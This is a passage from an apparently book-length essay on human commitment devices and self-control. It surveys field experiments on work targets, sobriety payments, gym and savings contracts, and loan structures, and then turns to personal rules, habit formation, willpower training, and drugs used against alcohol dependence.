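A better test of demand for commitment is to offer people a choice between an ordinary pay scheme and a dominated one, which never pays more and sometimes pays less. Someone who wants only money and trusts herself to follow through on her plans has no reason to choose the dominated scheme.

Kaur and colleagues ran a 13-month experiment with 102 data-entry workers in Mysore, India. The workers normally earned 0.03 rupees for each field they typed accurately, plus a small fee for coming to work. On some days, each worker could also set herself a target. If she reached it, she earned the normal rate, but if she fell short, she earned half that rate for everything she typed that day. With a target of 5,000 fields, a worker who typed 5,200 would earn 156 rupees for her typing, the same as without a target. If she typed only 4,800, she would earn 72 rupees instead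 of 144.

When workers were present and had the option, they set a target 36 percent of the time, or 28 percent if absences count as refusals. One worker in six never set a target, while the quarter who set them most often did so at least 60 percent of the time. Offering the option raised output by 2 percent on average, including the days when workers declined it, which implies an increase of about 6 percent when they accepted. Kaur and colleagues calculate that the firm would have had to raise the piece rate by 18 percent to get the same increase.

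The workers chose their targets sensibly and missed only 2.6 percent of them. When the researchers set the targets, the higher ones raised output, but workers missed 9 to 14 percent of them and lost so much pay that their earnings did not rise significantly.

Some workers might have set targets out of confusion or to please the researchers, but their choices suggest that many understood what they were doing. The firm paid everyone weekly, and output was 8 percent higher on payday than at the start of the pay week, which suggests that people worked less hard when the reward was further away. Workers whose output rose more than average on payday were 49 percent more likely than the others to choose targets, and having the option raised their output by 9 percent. Many workers experimented with targets at first. After two months, those with large payday increases were 20 percentage points more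 likely to choose targets than those with small ones, so people seem to have learned from experience whether a target helped them.

Two of the results do not fit the simple theory of present bias. Beta-delta discounting implies that effort should jump on payday itself, but output climbed steadily during the week. People with present bias should also be more willing to bind themselves the evening before than on the morning of the work, but take-up was about the same at both times. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers waited until morning because by then they knew more about what could make them miss a target, such as a slow network or a late bus. When this uncertainty was small, workers did choose targets more often the evening before.

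Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, tested a similar choice with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who reported drinking about three to nine standard drinks a day. The drivers came to a study office every day for three weeks and took a breathalyser test. Schilbach paid some of them more if they arrived sober and paid others the same regardless. Once a week, he let the rest choose in advance between the two arrangements.

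More than half of the men given the choice preferred the payment that depended on sobriety even when the unconditional payment was at least as high as the most they could earn by being sober. More than a third still preferred it when the unconditional payment was higher than that maximum. These men were poor, and to make their own drinking more expensive they gave up about 10 percent of a day's income even if they never arrived drunk. The men in the study are probably not typical of drinkers in general, since Schilbach recruited only heavy drinkers who had shown that they would come to the office three days in a row.

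Schilbach measured the effect of the sobriety payments by comparing men randomly assigned to receive them with men who received similar amounts unconditionally. The payments raised the share of visits at which the men were sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third. Because this is an effect of paying people to be sober, it might have been similar for men who had no wish to bind themselves. The men mostly moved their drinking to later in the day rather than drinking less overall, and the payments did not lead to any lasting reduction. Schilbach found no significant change in their working hours or earnings, although he could not rule out changes of 10 to 15 percent.

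The sobriety payments did have a large effect on saving. All of the men could save money at the study office, and those with sobriety payments saved over 50 percent more than those with unconditional ones. Some of the men, also chosen at random, had accounts that they could not draw on until the study ended. This restriction raised savings among men without sobriety payments, but not among men with them. Schilbach concludes that alcohol itself makes people short-sighted, so a man who stays sober during the day has less need for a restricted account. If he is right, the payments changed both the men's options and, by keeping them sober when they decided how much to save, the way they decided. That is a mild and temporary form of self-modification.

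### Promises with and without money

The smoking experiment also included a soft device. Bank staff offered 603 other smokers a choice of wallet-sized cards with unpleasant pictures, such as a blackened lung or a child on a respirator, to keep where they usually smoked. More than 99 percent took a card, but the cards had no detectable effect on quitting. A year later, 40 percent of the people interviewed remembered their card and knew where it was, and about one in twenty still used it to resist cravings.

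Devon Spika and three colleagues at Lund University compared soft and hard contracts in a trial published in 2024, with 1,629 members of a gym chain in Stockholm. They offered one group a soft contract, in which each person chose a number of gym visits per month, for one to four months, with no penalty for missing the goal. They offered another group the same contract and then the chance to make it a hard one by adding a deposit of between 10 and 1,000 Swedish kronor, which the person would lose by missing the goal. A control group received no offer.

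In both groups more than 82 percent accepted a contract, usually for 8 to 12 gym visits a month over four months. Of the group that could then add a deposit, 41 percent did. Over the first four months, people offered only the promise went to the gym about 8 percent more often than the control group, and people also offered the deposit went about 21 percent more often. The deposit option therefore seems to have added about 13 percentage points. If all of that increase came from the 41 percent who made a deposit, the deposit raised their visits by about 32 percent of the control group's average.

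Most people in the trial still missed their goals. Only about 20 percent of those offered the deposit reached the number of gym visits they had chosen, and slightly fewer of those offered only the promise did. People with low self-control were more likely to accept a contract but did not benefit more from it. Those who had gone to the gym least before the trial benefited most, and they were still going more often after their contracts ended.

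Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, also found effects that outlasted the commitment device. They paid employees of a large American company to use the company gym, and also offered some of them a commitment contract staking their own money. Payment alone had a strong effect while it lasted and a modest one at best afterwards. In the group offered the contract as well, the increase in gym use was still visible a year after the payments ended.

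Some devices are neither clearly hard nor clearly soft. The Green Bank sold its savers a locked coin box and kept the only key. The box was easy to break open, so the barrier was mostly psychological, but 167 of the 202 people who had opened the restricted account paid a small fee for one. Only two of the 202 chose automatic transfers from another account, which would have required no further effort. Many said they used their ordinary accounts too rarely for the transfers to be useful.

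### Take-up and effects compared

| Device | Take-up | Effect on everyone offered |
|---|---|---|
| Savings account locked until a goal (hard) | 28% | Savings up by 82% of the starting balance after a year |
| Deposit lost by failing a nicotine test (hard) | 11% | 3.3 to 5.8 points more passed at six months, and 3.4 to 5.7 at twelve |
| Half pay for missing one's own work target (hard) | 36% of the time when present | Output up 2% |
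| Payment only if sober (hard) | Over half when it could not pay more, over a third when it always paid less | Sober visits up 13 points among men assigned to it, total drinking unchanged |
| Gym contract with optional deposit (hard if money added) | Over 82% for the contract, 41% for the deposit | Visits up 21% |
| Gym contract without deposit (soft) | Over 82% | Visits up 8% |
| Picture cards for smokers (soft) | Over 99% | None detected |

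Many people who know of a conflict in their own behaviour try to resolve it when they get the chance. Nearly everyone accepts a soft device, but in most of these experiments only about a tenth to two fifths accept a hard one. The main exceptions are the MBA students' deadlines and the sobriety payments that could at best match the alternative. The refusals are hard to interpret. Some people had no conflict to resolve, like the quarter of smokers who did not say they wanted to stop at any point in their lives. Others may have expected to manage without help, or already had methods of their own. Few smokers signed the contract, but Giné and colleagues cite an estimate that 46 percent of American smokers seriously tried to stop in 1993 and 1994. Only 5.7 percent stayed off cigarettes for a month or more.

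This is evidence against the simplest form of the no-drive explanation, in which people who know of an inconsistency seldom act on it. A rickshaw driver who gives up a tenth of a day's income to discourage his own drinking clearly has a motive to act. But the explanation is compatible with people repairing an inconsistency when some other goal requires it, and each device served such a goal, whether health, money or a fiesta. None of the experiments offered people consistency for its own sake, so they cannot show whether anyone would have paid for it.

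The hard devices also moved behaviour toward people's earlier plans, at least while the devices were in force. Both the weak-means and the limited-worth explanations predict this direction. But the changes were often small, and many people who bound themselves still failed. Two thirds of the smokers who signed lost their deposits. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2020) reports that in another Philippine savings experiment, 55 percent of clients defaulted on contracts whose penalties they had chosen. Those failures fit the weak-means explanation best, because these people had accepted the sacrifices that changing required and still could not do it.

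## Why so little commitment is bought

The theory of present bias implies that people who foresee their own reversals should want protection against them. Laibson, in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015), calls this a problematic prediction because the economy contains so little commitment. He means pure commitment, which restricts future choices and brings no other benefit. This excludes a locked retirement account that also saves tax, or a locked savings account whose owner wants it to keep money from a spouse. In most experiments only a minority accept pure commitment, and few people will pay much for it. Markets supply hardly any unless behavioural economists or their students get involved. For example, Dean Karlan, who worked on both of the Green Bank experiments, was one of the three founders of stickK.

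People may buy so little commitment because few of them want to end their conflicts with themselves, as the no-drive explanation predicts. But sales understate how many people want to, because a person can leave her credit cards at home or keep chocolate out of the house without buying anything. Laibson also offers a different explanation, that even someone who knows her own present bias exactly will often find that a commitment's disadvantages outweigh its benefits.

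### The value of staying free

The exerciser from the earlier example has a β of one half. A session on Monday takes 6 units of effort that day and brings 8 units of benefit on Tuesday, so on Sunday she values it at +1, but on Monday she stays at home. Now suppose that with probability *p* she will be ill or exhausted on Monday, and the session will take 12 units of effort instead of 6. On such a day exercising is a mistake even by Sunday's standards, because the effort exceeds the benefit by 4.

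A binding promise makes her go whatever happens. On Sunday its value to her is

½ × [(1 − *p*) × 2 − *p* × 4] = ½ × (2 − 6*p*)

which is positive only if *p* is below one third. If two Mondays in five go badly, she would rather stay free, although she knows that she will then never exercise.

A penalty is more forgiving. Suppose she must pay slightly more than 2, on Monday itself, if she stays at home. On a good day going feels like −2 and staying at home feels slightly worse, so she goes. On a bad day going feels like 4 − 12 = −8, so she stays at home and pays. On Sunday the penalty is worth about

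½ × [(1 − *p*) × 2 − *p* × 2] = ½ × (2 − 4*p*)

and she will accept it if *p* is below one half. Above that she refuses both devices. She knows about her present bias and would like to overcome it on the good days, but she would pay the penalty too often. An exemption for bad days would help if anyone could verify them. Laibson assumes that nobody else can tell how costly a person's time is at a given moment, and the exerciser on Monday has every reason to exaggerate.

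Laibson's model concerns a one-time task, such as joining a company retirement plan. Each day, a person learns what an hour of her time is worth that day and decides whether to do the task or wait. Laibson sets β at 0.7 and assumes the task takes an hour. In his main example, the hour is equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to $40 on a given day. Waiting costs $5 a day, or $1,825 a year, roughly what a household earning $61,000 would lose in matching contributions from an employer.

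Even so, she does not want a deadline. Laibson's equations imply that without one, she waits for a day when the hour is worth less than about $14.70, and effort and delay together cost her about $16 on average. A deadline that forced her to act on the first day would cost her $20 on average, because that day might be a busy one. Someone with no present bias would act as soon as the hour was worth less than $20, at an average total cost of $15. Present bias therefore costs her about $1, and the deadline would cost her about $4 more than procrastinating does.

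Her answer depends on how much the value of her time varies and how much she loses each day she waits. With the same $5 daily loss, she would accept a free deadline if the hour were always worth between $8 and $32, because she would then gain less by waiting for a convenient day. If her time varies as much as in the main example, she wants a deadline only when waiting costs between about $11 and $37 a day. Below that, she prefers to wait for a convenient day, and above it, she would do the task immediately without a deadline.

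Partial naivety narrows the range. If she believes her β will be 0.85, she sees a use for the deadline only when waiting costs between about $15 and $27 a day. Even a small price can eliminate demand for the deadline. With time this variable, a fully sophisticated person gains at most about $2 from it, whatever the daily loss. Laibson guesses that setting up a commitment contract would cost about $5, including the trouble and any fee.

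In *Time Inconsistency, Sophistication, and Commitment*, Zhang and Greiner (2020) found that demand was similarly sensitive to price in a laboratory experiment with 87 participants. They measured how long each person would wait for a larger payment, and offered those who gave inconsistent answers a chance to settle a future choice in advance. Between 16 and 31 percent accepted when this was free, but only 3 to 7 percent did when it cost $2, with payments of at least $100 at stake. Only six of the 87 received money for these choices, so many may not have thought hard about them.

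Demand for commitment disappears at a price of $2, which could mean that people hardly care about their inconsistency. Laibson's calculation supports the limited-worth explanation instead. His procrastinator does care and has a tool that works, but she declines it because using it would leave her worse off than procrastinating. However, Laibson assumes this motive rather than observing it, and his calculation covers only one particular task. A smoker loses far more than a dollar by putting off quitting, and is no better off for waiting until a convenient day.

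### Misjudging one's own present bias

People who want a commitment device also have to choose one strong enough. If every Monday is a good day, only a penalty above 2 will get the exerciser to the gym, because on Monday the benefit of 8 counts for 4 and the cost is 6. But she chooses the penalty on Sunday, based on the β she expects to have.

| β she expects on Monday | How she expects exercising to feel | What she arranges | What happens |
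|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.4 − 6 = +0.4 | Nothing | She stays at home |
| 0.7 | 5.6 − 6 = −0.4 | A penalty of 1 | She stays at home and pays 1 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 4 − 6 = −2 | A penalty just above 2 | She exercises and pays nothing |

The person who expects a β of 0.7 knows herself better than the one who expects 0.8, but ends up worse off. She thinks anything above 0.4 will be enough and chooses 1 to be safe.

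If some Mondays go badly, the people who buy the penalty may even be the ones it won't help. Let *p* be 0.6. The person who knows her β is one half expects to pay a little over 2 on six Mondays in ten, so the penalty is worth about ½ × (0.8 − 1.2) = −0.2 to her and she declines it. The person who expects a β of 0.7 values her smaller penalty at ½ × (0.8 − 0.6) = +0.1 and accepts it. She then stays at home every Monday, good or bad, and pays the penalty each time.

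The Philippine savings experiment in *When Commitment Fails* had similar results. A rural bank offered clients an account to save for an expected expense, such as school fees. Clients who accepted had to make regular deposits, usually weekly, and chose a penalty that would go to charity if they fell three deposits behind. Of the 423 people offered the account, 114 opened one. Average bank savings among everyone offered it rose by 429 pesos (about $10) compared with a control group, a large effect for people who had saved almost nothing at the bank. But only 51 clients completed their plans. The other 63 defaulted, and the penalties they had chosen were worth about a day's wage. Of those who defaulted, 31 lost everything they had deposited.

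Too many of the defaults came early for bad luck to explain them. Illness or lost work would have caused defaults throughout the plans, but 35 of the 63 clients who defaulted never made a second deposit. Those 35 were 31 percent of all the savers, whereas people in the area reported emergencies at a rate of about 3 percent a week. Four in five clients had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed. John concludes that many had underestimated how strong a commitment they needed, and discovered this as soon as they had to find the money.

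John also tried to measure how well people knew themselves. Participants said how they would ideally divide ten restaurant vouchers over two years, and how many they would be tempted to use in the first. Among people whose choices between sums of money showed present bias, those who reported more temptation were less likely to open the account, but chose higher penalties if they did. This is what the exercise example predicts, but the measure is rough. Only 22 percent of the defaulters showed present bias in the money choices, compared with 17 percent of the whole sample. Clients with little say over their household's money were also more likely to default, so some may have found they could not save every week without a quarrel.

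These failures fit the weak-means explanation if the means of changing oneself include knowing how strong an incentive one needs. The bank also could do little for clients who knew they needed a larger penalty, because it could collect only from money already in the account. A client could name a month's income as her penalty but would lose only what she had deposited. Clients seem to have learned from the first round. When the bank offered a second, 71 percent of those who had defaulted declined, compared with 35 percent of those who had succeeded.

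### Committing to do more and to do less

Someone who accepts a contract by mistake reveals little about what she wants. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, looked for such mistakes in an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between $80 for certain and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never exceed the certain one, but 49 percent chose it. Similar contracts for 8 and 16 visits attracted 64 and 32 percent.

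Carrera and colleagues then offered the opposite contracts, such as one that paid $80 only for going 11 times or fewer. Between 27 and 34 percent of participants accepted these. Nearly half of those who had accepted a contract for more visits also accepted the one for fewer visits at the same threshold. Even though only one of her choices would take effect, a person cannot sensibly want to bind herself both to at least 12 visits and to at most 11. People who accepted one contract were more likely than others to accept its opposite.

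Carrera and colleagues suggest that many people accept these contracts because they misjudge the value of unfamiliar offers, or because they like to say yes. Even random errors inflate demand for something that few people want. If 5 percent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing wrongly, about 14 percent will accept it. Misreading does not seem to explain the result. Few people failed the attention and comprehension tests, and excluding them made almost no difference. People who expected to exercise often were also more likely to accept the contracts for more visits and less likely to accept those for fewer, so they could evidently tell the two apart.

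Carrera and colleagues measured people's wish to change independently of the contracts, using what they would pay for ordinary incentives. Someone who expects to go to the gym 12 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $12. If she would give up $14 for it, the additional $2 suggests that she values the incentive for making her go more often. On average, people valued this effect at the equivalent of $1.78 for each extra visit. However, those who would pay a higher premium were barely more likely to accept a commitment contract. The relationship was no stronger among people who had accepted only contracts for more visits.

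Without payment, participants expected to visit the gym 11.5 times in four weeks but went 7.2 times. Carrera and colleagues also made a randomly chosen group more aware of this inconsistency by showing them a graph of their past visits and telling them that earlier participants had overestimated their own attendance by about one visit a week. This lowered the group's forecasts, although they remained too optimistic. It also reduced demand for the contracts for more visits, probably because people became less confident that they would reach the threshold.

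The same information raised the premium people would pay for ordinary incentives. People who did not receive it would pay a premium of 66 cents for each extra dollar per visit, and the information added $1.36 to that. Learning more about their inconsistency therefore made people more willing to pay to correct it, but less willing to risk $80 on a contract. This is better evidence against the no-drive explanation than the take-up figures are. It also fits the limited-worth explanation, because demand for an expensive tool fell while people's motive grew stronger.

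The contracts did increase exercise. A randomly chosen group received the conditional $80 for 12 visits whether or not they had wanted it, and it led those who had wanted it to make about 3.5 more visits over the four weeks. But 35 percent of the people who accepted such contracts missed their targets. Carrera and colleagues fitted a model of present bias to the data and estimated that people's β averaged 0.55, while they believed it was 0.84. In that model, accepting the 12-visit contract left people worse off by the equivalent of $18.69 on average, even after counting the health benefits. The average loss was $7.91 for the 8-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit one. Paying everyone $1.90 per visit would have increased average attendance as much as offering the 12-visit contract, and more efficiently.

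These estimates are based on each person's long-run preferences, which in the exercise example means favoring what she wants on Sunday over what she wants on Monday. Schelling doubted that an outsider was entitled to do this. The choice matters less here because a person who skips the gym and forfeits $80 has lost by either standard.

Take-up is therefore a poor measure of how many people want to be consistent. Some people accept contracts by mistake or to be agreeable, and people who know themselves well may decline because they see that a contract will not help them. The share of people who accepted hard devices in other experiments may therefore overstate or understate the share who wanted to be consistent.

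### Demand that is better targeted

The gym contracts may be an unfavourable case. As Carrera and colleagues point out, participants risked $80 of the researchers' money on a contract they had never tried, and people may choose more carefully with more at stake or more practice. The Indian data-entry workers in Kaur and colleagues' experiment had both. With practice, the workers who slackened most when payday was far off became the most likely to choose targets. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization, suggests that the workers used the targets to stop themselves from going home early rather than to achieve more. Such modest targets leave room for a bad day, so workers give up little flexibility by choosing them.

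Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger also found more demand for commitment among people who were inconsistent about when to do tedious work. But 59 percent of their participants accepted a free commitment, while only 33 percent showed present bias. Demand fell sharply when commitment had even a small price. Zhang and Greiner found no relationship between inconsistency and demand for commitment in participants' laboratory choices.

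*Appointments* (2021), a trial of ways to encourage men to take an HIV test, reports that 51 percent of the men wanted a financial commitment device. The device raised testing by 11 to 13 percentage points among the men who wanted it, but giving them an appointment, a simpler tool, was nearly twice as effective. Many of the men evidently wanted help carrying out a plan, so the result supports the weak-means explanation for the financial device.

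Two studies of expensive loans show how much the demand for commitment depends on self-knowledge. Allcott and colleagues (2022) studied Americans who take payday loans, which are small, short-term loans at high interest. They predicted their future borrowing to within 4 percentage points on average and were willing to pay for an incentive to avoid it, although the incentive worked less well than they expected.

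Pawnshop customers in Mexico City were much less realistic. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 4,500 borrowers who had pawned valuables, usually gold jewellery. Under the usual contract, borrowers repay whenever they like within three months and lose the jewellery if they fail. These borrowers put their chance of getting it back at 92 percent on average, but 44 percent of loans ended in default. Other borrowers had to pay monthly, with a small fee for lateness, which reduced defaults by 17.5 percent and the average cost of borrowing by 19 percent. When a third group could choose between the two contracts, only 11 percent chose monthly payments.

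Unlike most experiments with commitment devices, this one also measured what the people who refused would have gained. DiTraglia and colleagues estimate that monthly payments would have saved these people at least as much as they would save the average borrower, and that hardly any of them would have lost money. Travel costs and the need for ready cash did not change this result. A borrower would have needed a discount rate above 1,000 percent to prefer the flexible contract out of impatience alone.

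The value of flexibility therefore cannot explain most of these refusals, and this counts against the limited-worth explanation here. DiTraglia and colleagues suspect overconfidence, although neither their measure of it nor their measure of present bias predicted who would choose monthly payments. If they are right, the refusals are not evidence for the no-drive explanation either, because a borrower who feels sure she will get her jewellery back does not think there is a failure to prevent.

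## Habits, personal rules and drugs that change wants

A commitment device restricts a person's later options or attaches penalties to them, but doesn't change what she wants. She can also try to change herself so that she resists temptation or no longer feels it. People have long tried to do this through personal rules and practice, and since the mid-twentieth century they have also used drugs.

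### Personal rules

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower as a bargain between a person's present self and her later ones. Nobody enforces a personal rule such as "exercise every weekday", but in Ainslie's account she keeps it because she treats today's choice as a precedent. She does not know what she will do next week, and her best evidence is what she has done in similar circumstances, so if she skips today, she will expect to skip again.

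The exerciser from the earlier examples, with a β of one half, values Monday's session at −2 on Monday and each later session at +1. If she thinks about Monday alone, she stays at home. If she believes that Monday's choice determines whether she goes to this session and the next three, going is worth −2 + 3 = +1, and she goes. A weaker link between Monday's choice and later sessions can be enough. If going on Monday makes each of the next ten sessions 30 percentage points more likely, it is again worth −2 + 3 = +1. At 10 points, it is worth −2 + 1 = −1, and the rule fails. Her present bias is the same in every case, and only the effect she expects Monday's choice to have on later sessions changes.

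*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes an experiment in which Kirby and Guastello tested this. For each participant, they found a smaller sum that he preferred today to a larger one in six days, although he preferred the larger one when both were further off. They then told participants that they would face the same choice four more times, at ten-day intervals, and could choose differently each time. A third of them switched to the larger sum. When the experimenters also suggested that today's choice was the best guide to the later ones, 46 percent switched, although the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference. When participants had to make one choice for the whole series, 84 percent took the larger sums. Most people who would have gained from setting a precedent therefore did not set one.

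It is not obvious why one lapse should make others more likely. The exerciser could skip Monday and start on Tuesday, and if she knows this, the threat of a collapse gives her no reason to exercise on Monday. Bénabou and Tirole explain the link with a model in which people are unsure how strong their will is. People discover its strength during a craving but cannot accurately recall the feeling afterwards, so they have to judge themselves by what they did.

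Suppose a drinker faces two Saturdays. On each, he can start drinking in the morning, which is worth 5 to him, or try to stay sober. If he tries but gives in during the afternoon, the day is worth 8. If he holds out, he suffers a craving worth −10 and gains later benefits worth 26, for a total of 16. In the morning, he gives double weight to the pleasure of drinking at once. In the afternoon, he gives the craving double weight if he is weak-willed and normal weight if he is strong-willed.

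On the second Saturday, he has no later self whose confidence he could raise by holding out. If he is weak-willed, he will give in, because the craving counts as 20 and holding out brings only 18 more than giving in. In the morning, he compares drinking at once, which is worth 10, with trying to hold out, which is worth 16 if he is strong-willed and 8 if he is weak-willed. He tries only if he thinks he has at least a one in four chance of being strong-willed.

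Now suppose that he is weak-willed but begins the first Saturday thinking there is an even chance of it. If he gives in, he will remember it a week later, conclude that he is weak, and start drinking in the morning, which makes the second Saturday worth 5 instead of 8. Avoiding that loss of 3 raises the reward for holding out today from 18 to 21, which is more than 20, so he stays sober. If he were likely to forget half of his lapses, the reward would rise only to 19.5, and he would drink.

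Memory may explain some habits that otherwise look pointless. Ainslie notes that patients who write down their impulsive acts tend to commit fewer of them, and many households keep rent and food money in separate envelopes that anyone could open. Bénabou and Tirole interpret both habits as ways of making lapses harder to forget. Such rules are common. In a survey they cite of members of an American pension fund, 37 percent set themselves a detailed budget, and 45 percent of those said their spending would otherwise rise a great deal.

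The model also implies that outside control can weaken a person's self-control. If the drinker's family locks away the bottles on the first Saturday, he stays sober but learns nothing about his will. If he had too little confidence to try alone, he will have no more a week later. A commitment device could weaken its user's self-control in the same way, although people with very little confidence still benefit from the control.

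### When rules become compulsions

Some lapses are sensible. A runner should stay indoors in a storm, and a dieter may do better to eat a dessert the host made specially. But an exception can look like weakness afterwards, especially to someone who knows he is good at inventing excuses. Bénabou and Tirole work out which patterns of behaviour are self-sustaining when some days are harder than others.

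| Pattern | Strong-willed person | Weak-willed person |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Gives in on hard days only | Always gives in |
| Flexible rule | Gives in on hard days only | Gives in on hard days only |
| Bright line | Never gives in | Gives in on hard days only |
| Compulsive | Never gives in | Always gives in |

The flexible rule is often the best, but it only works if the person reliably remembers which days were hard. If he can always claim afterwards that the day was exceptional, the rule stops working, and he either loses some self-control or becomes too strict. In the compulsive pattern, a strong-willed person keeps going even on days when his calmer self would want him to stop, because he is afraid of what stopping would prove. The rule does not help weak-willed people at all. Bénabou and Tirole use this pattern to explain misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, and find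 it more likely when self-confidence is low. Ainslie also connects the force of rules with compulsion, since every small choice can become a test of the whole will.

Some people seem to know that their rules are too strict, and they bind themselves to indulgence. In an experiment by Kivetz and Simonson, participants chose which prize they would receive if they won. About a quarter chose a luxury such as a massage over at least as much cash, explaining that they would have spent the cash on something like rent. When the alternative to cash was grocery credit, 92 percent took the cash.

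Personal rules give people a reason to become more coherent. *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, a law-review article, argues that an intention can prevail for long only if it is stable, and that stability requires the standard properties of rationality, including preferences that are not circular and do not change with the setting. A dieter who makes an exception for birthday cake, for example, will soon use many birthdays as an excuse to eat cake. On this view, people want coherence because it helps them resist temptation, which is close to Omohundro's reason for expecting it in machines. But a compulsive rule replaces one departure from a person's long-run interests with another. An overspender who becomes a miser is more predictable, but may be no closer to getting what he wants.

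### Habits

A habit saves the effort that following a rule requires each time. When someone repeats an act in the same setting, such as running before breakfast, the setting gradually begins to prompt the act without deliberation. The exerciser's present bias matters only because a session takes 6 units of effort. If practice reduced the effort to 3, she would go every Monday with the same β of one half, because half of the benefit of 8 is 4, which is more than the effort. But before the effort falls, she has to get through the early sessions, which still feel like −2.

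People with good self-control seem to rely more on habits than on resisting temptation. Galla and Duckworth (2015), in *More than Resisting Temptation*, ran six studies with 2,274 participants to find out why people with good self-control have so many good outcomes yet report less inhibition in daily life. In one study, teenagers with better self-control before a five-day meditation retreat had stronger meditation habits three months later, and those habits accounted statistically for their meeting their goals. In another, study habits linked self-control to homework, grades and staying in college for the first year. *How Does Self-Control Promote Health Behaviors?* relays Galla and Duckworth's suggestion that people with good self-control remove obstacles from their surroundings, which makes it easier to repeat a behavior.

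The evidence on exercise is mixed. Gillebaart and Adriaanse (2017), in *Self-control Predicts Exercise Behavior by Force of Habit*, found the same pattern among people recruited at a gym. In *Don't Mind If I Do*, people with more self-control felt less aversion to healthy eating and to study, but self-control did not predict how much they exercised. All of this evidence is correlational. A student from an orderly home may have good habits, good grades and high self-control without any of the three causing the others.

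Experiments that try to create habits have had much weaker results. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week digital programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. The programmes combined messages, planning and small rewards in different ways, and 45 percent of them significantly raised weekly visits, by 9 to 27 percent. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, points out that this was only 0.14 to 0.40 visits a week more than the control group's 1.48. The researchers followed visits for another ten weeks, according to the *Ventura Breeze*. Only 8 percent of the programmes still had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

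Eight percent is about four programmes. With more than 50 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, two or three would appear significant by chance, so four lasting successes are hard to distinguish from chance. However, each programme had only about a thousand participants, too few to detect a small lasting effect. Milkman and colleagues report that the programmes that worked at first had carry-over effects in proportion to those in earlier research. The participants had all signed up for a programme to build an exercise habit, so lack of interest probably doesn't explain the small effects.

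The most successful programme gave people a tiny reward for returning to the gym after a missed workout. That fits Ainslie's account fairly well, because someone who returns at once has less reason to see the lapse as a precedent. But Collins notes that it significantly outperformed fewer than half of the other programmes.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *Can financial incentives help people trying to establish new habits?*, studied 690 new gym members, on the theory that a payment might work best when someone is already trying to change. The members planned to come three times a week, but those offered no reward came about twice in the first week and once a week by the end of the second month. A reward of $30 or $60 for nine visits in six weeks slightly increased attendance during those weeks and had no effect afterwards. The $60 reward worked hardly any better than the $30 one.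 Carrera and colleagues suspect that overconfidence weakened the incentive, because people who expect to come three times a week think they will earn the reward without trying.

Four earlier trials paid people $10 or more per visit, and attendance rose sharply while the payments continued. In most of them, little or none of the increase lasted afterwards, although a 2009 experiment by Charness and Gneezy is an exception. The new gym members had a motive, since they had paid to join, but they lacked a way to turn early sessions into a habit, as the weak-means explanation would predict.

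### Training the will

Self-control training is based on the idea that willpower works like a muscle, so any exercise that strengthens it should help people resist whatever tempts them. People train for about two weeks on tasks such as brushing their teeth with their non-dominant hand or avoiding slang. The idea comes from the strength model of self-control, which also predicts that willpower tires with use.

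Friese, Frankenbach and colleagues (2017), in *Does self-control training improve self-control?*, combined 33 studies with 2,616 participants, most of them students. They counted only effects on something other than the trained task, in nearly every case measured at least a day after training. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 62 percent of untrained people, compared with 50 percent if training had no effect.

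Journals tend to publish successes, so small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. Corrections for this reduced the estimate to between 0.13 and 0.24, or 55 to 59 percent. The effects also tended to be smaller when the control group had a task of its own, and when no author was a proponent of the strength model. An earlier analysis of nine studies had put the effect at 1.07, but three of them reported implausibly large results.

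Later work has not strengthened the case. *Twelve weeks of self-control training does not reduce aggression* (2023) reports no benefit over an active control group after four or twelve weeks. The strength model's other prediction, that willpower tires with use, is also in doubt. In *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, Carter and McCullough (2014) found that the apparent effect fell from 0.62 standard deviations to about zero after correction for publication bias.

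More intensive programmes may do better. In *Taking charge*, Mrazek, Mrazek and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned college students to an intensive course and reported dramatic and lasting gains. The students met as many temptations as before but became better at resisting them. However, the students supplied the data themselves, through questionnaires, nightly journals and reports during the day, and people who have worked hard at a course may be inclined to say it helped. Teaching children specific techniques, such as thinking about a sweet's shape rather than its taste, also has some support. Friese and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an effect size of 0.32 on self-control.

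### Drugs that punish and drugs that reduce the want

Disulfiram, used to treat alcohol dependence since around 1950, is closer to a commitment device than to self-modification. The body turns alcohol into a toxic substance, acetaldehyde, and then quickly breaks that down. Disulfiram blocks the second step, so a person who drinks becomes flushed and sick, with a pounding heart. The drug can remain active for up to two weeks after the last dose. A drinker who takes it in the morning has set a penalty for drinking that evening, but he may want the drink as much as ever.

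A drinker who takes disulfiram, which makes him ill if he drinks, can stop taking the pills. Fuller and colleagues (1986), in *Disulfiram Treatment of Alcoholism*, randomly assigned 605 men at American veterans' hospitals to a full dose, a dose too small to work, or no disulfiram. About a fifth of each group stayed sober for a year, and the groups did not differ significantly. Most of the men did not take their medication reliably, so the penalty for drinking still depended on the willpower it was supposed to replace.

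Naltrexone makes drinking less rewarding and often weakens the craving for alcohol by blocking the opioid receptors through which alcohol gives part of its pleasure. The effect is moderate. *Pharmacotherapy for Alcohol Use Disorder* (McPheeters et al., 2023), a review of 118 trials, estimates that about 11 people have to take naltrexone for one of them to avoid a return to heavy drinking.

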